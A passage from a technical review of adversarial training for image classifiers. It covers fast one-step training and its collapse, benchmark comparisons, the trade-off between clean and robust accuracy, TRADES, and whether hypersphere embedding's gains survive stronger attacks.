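Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training data to make the network give a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. They argue that one-step perturbations for images of the same class share a faint pattern, and that the network learns to identify the class from this pattern. The network then classifies FGSM examples correctly without becoming robust. Kurakin and colleagues give a similar explanation for label leaking.

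To test the idea, they penalised whatever the perturbations for each class had in common. At a budget of 16/255, training with a random start normally ended at 0% accuracy under PGD-10. With the penalty, it ended at 34.0%, although AutoAttack reduced this to 14.8%. One pass of training on clean images also restored collapsed networks, as it can restore networks with backdoors, but the collapse tended to come back. Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks contain a few weights far from the average for their layer. Penalising these outliers kept all three runs stable.

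These experiments show that the penalties work, but they do not necessarily show that shared patterns cause the collapse. In a further test, perturbations for the same class resembled one another less in one-step training than in PGD training, which would be unexpected if they carried a common trigger. Pan's results also suggest that the damage is spread widely through the network. Restoring the most heavily changed layers to their earlier values raised accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

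### Adapting the step size

Teymourian and colleagues blame steps of a fixed size, which let the network learn to resist changes of exactly that size. They choose the step size using second-order information, meaning how quickly the gradient changes. Computing this exactly would be far too slow, so they compare two gradients that training already produces, one at the start of the attack and one at the finished adversarial example. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the loss is nearly linear between those points and a large step is safe.

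This comparison also gives a little advance warning. In one run, the gradients began to agree less at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged.

Their method, SORA, sets the largest allowed step for the next batch to

α* = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

where v is a running measure of how straight the loss is, with 1 meaning perfectly straight. At a budget of 8/255, the step stays at its ceiling of 16/255 until v falls below about 0.68. If v drops to 0.5, the step shrinks to about 10/255. SORA then gives each pixel value its own random step between zero and α*.

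On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step almost all the time, so adjusting the step size did very little. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.9% with N-FGSM and 35.5% with SORA. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, N-FGSM reached 15.5% and SORA 18.6%, and SORA was also about eight points more accurate on clean images. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets. A method that is stable on CIFAR-10 may therefore need retesting on new kinds of images.

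In an experiment on PathMNIST, removing SORA's adaptive step size cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random step for each pixel value cut it by only 0.2 points. The adaptive step size seems to account for nearly all of the benefit on this dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the emphasis that Teymourian and colleagues place on variety.

### Do one-step methods match PGD training?

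Papers on fast adversarial training often use different networks and training schedules, so their results are difficult to compare. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each three times with different random seeds. On CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18, a small standard network, with 100 passes over the data and no extra images. These are some of the results at 8/255, where ± gives the standard deviation between seeds:

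| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.4% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 |
| Gradient alignment | 79.4% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 |
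| Free training | 75.2% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 |
| Random start (Wong and colleagues) | 77.7% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 |
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 |

NuAT smooths the loss by penalising differences between the logits for clean and altered images, and LIET removes information about the correct label during training. (Pan and Yao are also among the creators of LIET, but they have published the code for the whole comparison.)

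Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. This holds for the version of PGD training in the first row, which several one-step methods beat by more than five points. None of them beats the version with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights as the final model. Which version is the fair comparison depends on whether the one-step methods also used weight averaging.

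According to the description of the experiments, every method used weight averaging. The first two rows should then be nearly the same, but they differ by six points. The first row is probably PGD training without averaging, while the one-step methods used it. The result for plain FGSM supports this. In Pan's later experiments with the same set-up, the current, unaveraged weights collapsed after about 20 passes, and Pan attributes the benchmark's much better score to the averaged weights. Comparing the one-step methods with the first row therefore gives them an advantage that doesn't come from the attack.

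LIET trains in 37% of the time the averaged version takes. Its robust accuracy is half a point lower on CIFAR-10, about a quarter of a point lower on CIFAR-100, and 0.1 points higher on Tiny-ImageNet. This is a good trade-off for many purposes, although LIET's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also 1.7 points lower. NuAT is slightly more robust than LIET on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 14.4%, compared with 26.6% for LIET.

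You and Lee found broadly similar results in a separate comparison on the same kind of network. FGSM-PGI matched PGD-10's accuracy under AutoAttack with well under half the training time, while N-FGSM was about three points behind. Their PGD result is four points higher than the one in Pan and Yao's first row, which is another sign that that row is a weak baseline.

Some methods' results also vary widely between runs, which an average doesn't show. The random-start method has a standard deviation of 5.33 points in the table, so a single run could give a result far from the 43% average. ELLE, a smoothing method, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which suggests that at least one of its three runs collapsed. PGD training takes more computation per run, but it doesn't need repeated runs to find one that worked.

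Pan's newer method matches averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 in about half the time, and leads it by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. However, Pan tuned the method's loss for each dataset, and that loss penalizes changes to the logits, which the PGD baseline's loss does not. You and Lee found that a penalty of this kind also improves PGD training, so some of the lead probably comes from the loss rather than the faster attack.

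## How much ordinary accuracy is lost?

In 2016, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network by less than one percentage point, but the network resisted only one-step attacks. Resistance to multi-step attacks requires giving up more accuracy. PGD training reduced the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%.

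The loss grows with the perturbation budget. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained a narrower CIFAR-10 network that reached 92.2% with ordinary training. They tried PGD training on adversarial images only, and also on the half-clean batches that Kurakin and colleagues recommended:

| Budget | Clean, adversarial only | Clean, half-clean batches | Under PGD, adversarial only | Under PGD, half-clean batches |
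|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 90.1% | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 88.3% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 84.7% | 41.9% | 37.6% |

With perturbations of up to 8/255, training on batches that are half clean and half adversarial, rather than fully adversarial, raises clean accuracy by about five percentage points but lowers robustness by more than four. The true loss of robustness may be larger, because PGD can badly overestimate the robustness of networks trained on mixed batches.

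### The gap across published models

Papers on robust models usually give a clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network would score. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, worked out the difference for 186 models on RobustBench. The gaps below are averages, in percentage points:

| Test | Models | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Direct matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
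| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The gap to the best ordinary model reflects both the accuracy lost to adversarial training and differences between architectures. The matched comparison better isolates the drop from adversarial training, but many of the architectures have no published ordinary accuracy. For these, Bunzel used a proxy, a related architecture with a known score. For example, WideResNet-40-8 stands in for WideResNet-70-16, which is deeper and twice as wide. Proxies account for 94 of the 184 matches, and the last column excludes them.

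The proxies make little difference on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet comparison uses none. But the average gap of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 looks wrong. Bunzel places the most robust CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy would then be 95.34%, which is what WideResNet-40-8 reaches on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average therefore seems to include baselines from the wrong dataset, and 14.0 points is a safer estimate, although it is based on only ten models.

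Only two of the 184 matched models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. But among the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the ten most robust trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points on average, about half the gap for the whole group. Better networks and more data can raise both ordinary and robust accuracy, so the trade-off is easiest to see when only the training objective changes.

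### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some loss of ordinary accuracy may be unavoidable, because ordinary networks use features that are informative on clean images but easy to manipulate. They prove this for an artificial problem in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Another d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

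With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on that average.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Relying on the strong feature alone makes the classifier robust to the attack but lowers its clean accuracy by about five points.

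No combination of the features avoids this. Suppose the strong feature is −1 and the weak ones point to +1. This could be a clean example of class +1 whose strong feature is wrong, or an attacked example of class −1. The two look the same, so the classifier must give them the same label. Clean examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. To reach 99% clean accuracy, a classifier must get at least four fifths of them right, so it gets at least four fifths of the matching attacked examples wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a clean accuracy of 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to δp/(1 − p). More data does not help, because the conflict is in the distribution.

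Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers that distinguished handwritten fives from sevens. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label. When they trained ordinary classifiers on the most informative pixels and then added weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This reasonably supports the idea, but classifying two digits with a linear model is a much simpler task than classifying ImageNet.

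### Can a small change alter the true class?

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this artificial problem does not produce proper adversarial examples. When an example of class +1 has a strong feature of −1, only its weak features indicate the correct label, and the attack makes those indicate −1 as well. Nobody who saw the altered example could tell that it had been a +1. It seems unfair to call the answer −1 a mistake, since the attack has in effect changed the class.

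*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler case of this. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the class alternates in strips of width ε, so an attacker with budget ε can always move an input into a strip of the other class. The classifier that is perfect on clean inputs therefore has a robust accuracy of zero, while one that labels every input positive has a clean and robust accuracy of 50%.

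Photographs of different classes seem to be far enough apart that the usual perturbations cannot make them overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes. The closest pair was 0.212 apart, or about 54/255, so the two images would still be about 38/255 apart if an attacker moved each towards the other by 8/255. They prove that when classes are separated in this way, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member has perfect clean and robust accuracy, because a change of less than half the separation cannot bring the input closer to another class. They conclude that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is not inherent.

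The distances are weaker evidence than they look, because almost any two photographs, even two of cats, differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values. The proof also assumes that the classifier has access to every possible member of each class, while a real network learns from 50,000 examples. Still, people see the same object before and after a change of 8/255, so changes of class probably explain little of the loss on CIFAR-10. They matter at larger budgets. When Tsipras and colleagues attacked robust CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 0.125, or about 32/255, the altered images often looked like another class.

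### Too little data

If an accurate and robust classifier exists, training is failing to find it. Yang and colleagues' best evidence for this is that their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had almost no trade-off on training images but a large one on test images. It correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones, compared with 83.5% of clean test images and 43.5% of attacked ones.

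Adding dropout to training with the TRADES loss raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 48.6% to 52.3%, but clean accuracy rose by only 0.2 points and remained nine points below the ordinary network's.

Other evidence suggests that a shortage of data alone does not explain the loss. Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it as they added more. If scarcity alone caused the loss, one would expect the opposite. The result agrees with Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training acts as a regulariser. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also proves that, in its simplified model of the data, a fixed loss of clean accuracy remains even with unlimited examples, except in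 a special case.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) gives a more optimistic result for two-class problems in which the classifier can take any shape. Under mild conditions, the boundary of the best robust classifier stays within a distance proportional to √ε of the boundary that is best for clean accuracy, or proportional to ε if that boundary is smooth. The paper also cites Nakkiran's argument that robustness conflicts with simplicity, so accuracy suffers when the classifier is too simple, for instance linear.

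This is consistent with the artificial problem above, because the budget there is large enough to reverse the weak features, while Morris and colleagues show that the displacement vanishes as the budget shrinks. Their guarantee for finite data needs more than ε^(−1.5d) examples, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, that number has thousands of digits, so we can infer little from the theorem about what is possible with 50,000 images.

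Fragile features and limited data probably combine to cause the loss of ordinary accuracy. A network can memorise its training images without using fragile features, but to classify new images it needs features that generalise, and robust features may take many more examples to learn.

### TRADES: choosing a point on the trade-off

Zhang and colleagues built a training method around the two ways in which a classifier can fail under attack. Either it is wrong on the original image, or it is right on the original and wrong on some allowed change. No image falls into both groups, so

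robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The second term is called boundary error because those images lie within ε of the boundary between classes. For example, Mądry and colleagues' network has 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its ordinary error is 12.9% and its measured boundary error is 43.1%, which add up to its 56.0% error under attack.

Training cannot minimise these errors directly, because a count of mistakes does not change smoothly with the weights. Cross-entropy on the clean image can replace the ordinary error. For the boundary error, Zhang and colleagues use the fact that if the network is right on x and wrong on x′, its two answers must differ. The boundary error is therefore no larger than the share of images on which some allowed change alters the answer. Replacing "the answers differ" with a smooth measure of difference gives the TRADES objective:

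min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f gives the network's output, and x′ is any allowed altered version of x. D is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes. The attack searches for the x′ that changes the output most. It starts from x plus slight random noise, because at x itself the difference and its gradient are both zero. The correct label appears only in the first term.

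The weight 1/λ sets the price of inconsistency. In the example with alternating strips, a weight near zero leads to the classifier that is perfect on clean inputs, and a very large weight leads to the one that always gives the same answer. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and tested it with PGD-20 at about 8/255:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
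| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first gains in robustness sacrifice little clean accuracy, but later gains sacrifice more. Raising the weight on robustness from 0.1 to 1 improves robustness by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about four, while raising it from 3 to 5 improves robustness by one point and lowers clean accuracy by two.

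On a larger network, a weight of 6 gave 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under PGD-20. PGD training had reached 87.3% and 47.0%, and an ordinary network had 95.3% clean accuracy. A weight of 1 gave 88.6% and 49.1%, both higher than PGD training.

That advantage depends on the network and the attack. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, compared the two methods under AutoAttack, using a weight of 1. On a WideResNet, TRADES was 3.7 points more robust than PGD training, with almost the same clean accuracy. On a ResNet-18 it was 3.6 points more accurate on clean images and 4.1 points less robust, which is just a different point on the trade-off. (The tendency of TRADES to make networks look more robust than they are is the subject of *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024).)

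### Attempts to reduce the loss

MixedNUTS, a 2024 method by Bai and colleagues, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one without further training. Its clean accuracy of 95.2% is 4.27 points below that of the best ordinary model, the smallest gap among the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's L∞ comparison. However, it has to run both classifiers on every image.

Wang and colleagues' method, Generalist, instead combines the weights of two copies of a network, so the finished model is no larger than usual. It trains one copy on clean images and the other on adversarial images, and keeps a running average of a weighted mix of the two. Late in training, it copies this average back into both every five passes over the data, so that each can specialise for a while without drifting too far from the other.

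On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Generalist reached 89.1% clean accuracy and 46.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.3% and 44.4% for PGD training. But that baseline closely resembles PGD training without weight averaging. Pan and Yao's averaged version reached 82.4% and 50.5% on the same architecture, so Generalist had higher clean accuracy than that version but was less robust.

The gains on ImageNet are smaller:

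| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard adversarial training | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Generalist | 65.5% | 35.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Standard adversarial training | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Generalist | 68.9% | 39.6% |

These tests used 5,000 images, so the 0.9-point gain in robustness on ResNet-50 amounts to 46 images. Wang and colleagues also doubled the number of training passes for ImageNet. If the baselines did not get the same extra training, the difference could account for part of the improvement.

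Some of the usual accuracy loss may bring no gain in robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, selected CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget could make it misclassify. Weakening the perturbations on these images during training improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness, while doing the same to the other images badly damaged robustness. A likely reason is that the network would misclassify most images so close to the decision boundary under a full-strength attack anyway.

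AdvProp uses adversarial images for a different purpose, to improve accuracy on clean ones. It trains on both kinds, with separate batch-normalisation layers for each and the rest of the network shared. In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) found that on ImageNet, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments on mixed batches, it is the separate scale and shift that matter, not the separate averages. They also help to explain why group normalisation had seemed to work with mixed batches in Xie and Yuille's experiments, which used a targeted attack. Under a stronger untargeted attack, robustness with a shared scale and shift fell to almost zero.

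Rebuffi and colleagues applied the idea to a Vision Transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes them together with a learned vector called the classification token. They trained one token for clean images and another for adversarial images, which added 768 parameters to the network's 86 million. With the clean token, ImageNet accuracy was 83.6%, 0.9 points above ordinary training, and further tuning raised the gain to 1.1 points. With the adversarial token, accuracy was 49.9% under PGD-40 at 4/255. When training used one-step attacks instead, clean accuracy fell more than a point below ordinary training, and the network had no robustness even with the adversarial token.

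The network has higher clean accuracy with one token and robustness with the other, so whoever runs it has to choose between them without knowing which images an attacker has altered. Rebuffi and colleagues can also blend the two tokens to get intermediate levels of clean and robust accuracy from a single network.

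## What does hypersphere embedding add, and do its gains survive stronger attacks?

Hypersphere embedding (HE) changes a network's last layer so that its output depends only on the directions of its features and class weights, not their lengths. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) took the idea from face recognition and added it to adversarial training in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*. On CIFAR-10, HE raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 5.4 points with almost no extra computation. Most of that gain comes from a weakness in the PGD-20 test. Under the stronger AutoAttack, HE's effect in comparisons between similar networks ranges from a gain of about one point to a loss of about one point.

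### Scores that depend only on angles

The last layer stores a weight vector W_l for each class l. It multiplies W_l by the features z to get the logit, and usually adds a constant for each class. The product depends on two lengths and an angle:

W_l · z = ‖W_l‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_l

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and θ_l is the angle between W_l and z. HE drops the constant and applies three operations:

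- Feature normalisation divides the features by their length: z̃ = z / ‖z‖.
- Weight normalisation does the same for each class: W̃_l = W_l / ‖W_l‖.
- The angular margin, m, lowers the cosine of the correct class during training, so the network has to do better than just getting the answer right.

After the two normalisations, every logit is a cosine between −1 and 1. All the normalised vectors lie on a sphere of radius one, which mathematicians call a hypersphere when it has many dimensions. The training loss is cross-entropy with the margin m and a scale s:

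L = −log [ e^(s(cos θ_y − m)) / ( e^(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ over l ≠ y of e^(s cos θ_l) ) ]

Suppose a network has two classes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), an image has features (3, 4), and the second class is correct. The logits are 3 and 4, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.73. Doubling the features to (6, 8) raises that probability to 0.88 and lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13, even though the predicted class stays the same.

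With HE, the features become (0.6, 0.8) whatever their original length, and the logits are 0.6 and 0.8. Without a scale, the correct class would get a probability of 0.55. With s = 15, the logits become 9 and 12, and the probability is 0.95. A margin of 0.2 then lowers the correct cosine from 0.8 to 0.6, equal to the wrong one, so the probability drops to 0.50 and the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.69. Training therefore keeps turning the features towards the correct weight vector, even though the network already classifies the image correctly.

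Hypersphere embedding needs the scale because unscaled cosines differ so little. With ten classes and no scale, even an image whose features pointed exactly at the correct weight vector and exactly away from the other nine would get a probability of only 45% for the correct class. The loss could therefore never fall below about 0.8.

Pang and colleagues used s = 15 and m = 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Their formula for the finished network's output leaves out both s and m, because the network picks the class with the largest cosine, and multiplying all the cosines by 15 does not change which is largest. However, leaving them out makes a large difference to an attack.

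### Why angles might help

Pang and colleagues argue that normalising the features makes attack steps more efficient. In a two-class problem without bias terms, the network's prediction depends on the sign of ‖W₀ − W₁‖ ‖z‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between z and W₀ − W₁. Both lengths are positive, so an attacker can change the prediction only by changing the sign of cos θ. But the product's gradient also has a part that shortens the features, and an attack that follows it wastes some of each step. Normalisation removes that part, so the attacks used in training should find damaging changes in fewer steps.

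To test this, they attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with and without normalised features in the attack's loss. Normalising the features lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 62.9% after one attack step, and from 50.4% to 33.8% after two. This large drop has another possible explanation. Ordinary networks tend to be very confident, which shrinks the cross-entropy gradient towards zero. Dividing by the length of the features makes the network less confident, so the attack may have improved because its gradient no longer vanished.

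Pang and colleagues also argue that HE shifts training towards hard examples. Without normalisation, a network can lower its loss on an easy image by lengthening the features, and images with long features have more influence on the weight update, so more of the update comes from images the network already gets right. Normalising the features prevents this. An easy image then contributes little once its cosine is close to 1, which leaves more of the update to the hard ones. In adversarial training, the hard images are mostly the attacked ones. Pang and colleagues measured the loss gradients and found that HE increased their size on adversarial images relative to clean ones.

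Weight normalisation is meant to help with class imbalance. Untargeted attacks produce some wrong labels more often than others, since a dog image is much easier to turn into a cat than into an aeroplane. Pang and colleagues derive that classes with more examples, or easier ones, tend to get longer weight vectors. They also find that training on an adversarial dog image moves the dog weights towards the cat weights in both length and direction, so the weights can swing back and forth during training. Normalisation fixes the length of every weight vector at one, so only its direction can change.

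The paper compares the margin to the one in a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

### Which part does the work?

Pang and colleagues added the operations to PGD training separately and together:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.75% | 53.97% |
| With feature normalisation | 86.43% | 54.46% |
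| With weight normalisation | 87.28% | 53.93% |
| With both | 86.20% | 58.95% |
| With both and the margin | 86.19% | 59.36% |

This result is odd if the arguments above are the main explanation. Feature normalisation alone should stop attacks from wasting steps and stop easy images from dominating, yet it adds only half a point. Nearly all of the gain appears when both normalisations are used. Training may compensate for either one alone, for instance by lengthening the class weights when the features can no longer be lengthened. But confining the logits to the range from −1 to 1 also requires both normalisations, and this limited range could raise the PGD score without making the network more robust.

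The margin matters more with TRADES, where a margin of 0.2 raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 60.4% to 62.0% and clean accuracy from 82.5% to 84.9%. Larger margins hurt, with clean accuracy falling to 74.7% at 0.5. Results with TRADES also depend on the scale, s. At a margin of 0.2, clean and PGD-20 accuracy were 89.3% and 50.3% with s = 1, 84.9% and 62.0% with s = 15, and 77.7% and 57.5% with s = 20.

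Pang and colleagues also propose a variant, m-HE, that applies the arccosine and uses −θ as the logit instead of cos θ. The slope of cos θ is steepest at 90 degrees, where an adversarial example has only just reached the boundary between two classes. At 150 degrees, well inside the wrong class, the slope is half as steep, so the strongest adversarial examples get less weight in training. The slope of −θ is the same at every angle.

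m-HE improved only slightly on HE. With PGD training, it raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 59.4% to 59.9% but lowered it by about two points under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary. The gain over HE was larger with fast and free adversarial training, at about 0.9 points under PGD-50, but with TRADES m-HE was slightly worse. Pang and colleagues suggest that m-HE suits methods that train only on adversarial images, but they report no AutoAttack result for it. Its logits are based on angles between 0 and π, which is also a narrow range, so m-HE probably shares any problem that HE has with PGD.

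Hypersphere embedding (HE) adds little training time. In the HE paper's fast-training experiment, it increased total time from 11.38 to 11.48 minutes and accuracy under PGD-50 from 46.4% to 52.6%.

### The gains, attack by attack

Pang and colleagues deserve credit for testing against many attacks, including one they designed for HE. These are their results for a WideResNet-34-10 at a budget of about 8/255:

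| Attack | PGD training | PGD training with HE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 59.70% | 63.77% | 4.1 |
| PGD-20 | 53.97% | 59.36% | 5.4 |
| PGD-500 | 51.63% | 57.59% | 6.0 |
| DeepFool | 57.26% | 61.56% | 4.3 |
| FAB | 51.23% | 54.45% | 3.2 |
| PGD-20, with s and m in the attack on HE | 53.97% | 55.25% | 1.3 |
| PGD-500, with s and m in the attack on HE | 51.63% | 52.54% | 0.9 |
| Feature attack | 52.38% | 52.88% | 0.5 |
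| SPSA, 80 steps | 65.67% | 65.97% | 0.3 |

Ordinary PGD computes its loss from the trained network's outputs, which are cosines without the scale s and margin m used in training. For the adaptive version, Pang and colleagues put both back, so that the attack raises the same loss that training lowers. This cut HE's gain under PGD-20 from 5.4 points in the main comparison to 1.3. HE is still ahead, as they point out, but with only about a quarter of its original advantage.

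The feature attack, which Daquan Lin published as code in 2019, targets the network's features instead of its class probabilities. Pang and colleagues cite it as a threat to feature scattering, a defence that generates a whole batch of adversarial examples jointly. RobustBench lists a feature-scattering network with 90.0% clean accuracy but only 36.6% under AutoAttack. Under the feature attack, networks with HE were barely more accurate than those with plain PGD training.

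SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs on randomly altered images. Here it used 128 of them per step, and its loss was the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one instead of cross-entropy. The accuracy of the PGD-trained network was still falling when the attack stopped, from 73.6% after 20 steps to 68.9% after 50 and 65.7% after 80. The gain of 0.3 points is therefore weak evidence either way.

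Under another attack, a version of Carlini and Wagner's, accuracy was 84.0% without HE and 84.1% with it. Clean accuracy was only two or three points higher, so the attack hardly worked on either network.

Each figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the fairest comparison in the table uses the lowest bound for each network. The lowest bounds are 51.23% for PGD training, under FAB, and 52.54% for HE, under the adaptive PGD-500 attack, a difference of 1.3 points.

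HE did worse in some combinations. Pang and colleagues added it to adversarial logit pairing, after replacing that method's targeted training attack with an untargeted one. Clean accuracy rose by 2.7 points and accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 52.3% to 57.7%, but accuracy fell from 49.6% to 48.6% under the feature attack and from 65.1% to 63.9% under 80-step SPSA. The PGD gain also shrank when the attack ran longer. Going from 20 steps to 500 lowered accuracy by almost six points with HE and by only about two without it.

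Adding HE to TRADES raised accuracy by 5.5 points under PGD-20 and 3.0 under the feature attack, but lowered it by 0.1 under FAB. FAB was the most damaging attack on both TRADES networks, so HE did not improve TRADES's lowest accuracy across the attacks.

### Why bare cosines weaken PGD

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, explain how small logits can mislead PGD. For a plain last layer, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the features is

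Σ over i ≠ y of p_i (W_i − W_y)

where y is the correct class and p_i is the probability of class i. Each term pushes the features away from the correct class and towards one wrong class, in proportion to that class's probability. Normally this helps the attacker, because the most probable wrong class is usually the easiest to reach.

If all the logits are close together, though, each of the C classes has a probability close to 1/C. The attack then pushes towards the average of all the classes. This direction depends only on the correct class and stays nearly the same from step to step, so a multi-step attack gains little from recomputing its gradient.

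Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.6 with the correct class, 0.5 with the nearest wrong class and −0.1 with each of eight others. If the weights are computed from unscaled cosines, the nearest wrong class gets only 19% of the total weight on wrong classes, although it is the only realistic target. Multiplying the cosines by s = 15 raises its share to 99.9%.

The margin changes only the correct class's cosine, so it has no effect on these shares. Restoring the scale must therefore cause almost all of the drop in accuracy from 59.4% to 55.3% in the adaptive PGD-20 test.

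Pang and colleagues' argument about efficient attack steps has a gap for the same reason. Their derivation assumes that one wrong class has a much higher probability than the other wrong classes, so that its term dominates the gradient. This is reasonable for an ordinary network but false when the logits are bare cosines.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of scale by multiplying the last-layer weights of an adversarially trained network by various powers of ten, which cannot change its predictions. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed the same, but accuracy under PGD was lowest near the original scale and rose when the logits were much larger or much smaller. Very large logits cause the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein had already described, and very small ones cause the averaging. AutoAttack avoids both problems, partly because its logits-ratio loss cancels the scale.

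*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) found the same symptom in the released HE network. Among 19 defended CIFAR-10 networks, it was one of two whose logits were all close to zero. These two never gave any class a probability above 0.51, while the other 17 reached probabilities close to 1 in their most confident predictions.

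Schwinn and colleagues then ran Auto-PGD on all the networks with four different losses. Their comparison includes a PGD-trained network by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, which makes a good baseline for HE because it has the same architecture, WideResNet-34-20:

| Loss used by Auto-PGD | Rice and colleagues | HE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
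| Cross-entropy | 56.89% | 61.62% | 4.7 |
| Largest wrong logit minus correct logit | 55.36% | 55.44% | 0.1 |
| Logits ratio | 56.00% | 56.28% | 0.3 |
| Jitter | 54.36% | 54.48% | 0.1 |

Jitter, their own loss, divides the logits by their largest absolute value, multiplies them by 10 and converts them to probabilities, which gives every network roughly the same scale. It also adds noise so that the attack tries more of the wrong classes. On the other network with tiny logits, rescaling alone cut measured accuracy from 52.3% to 18.3%.

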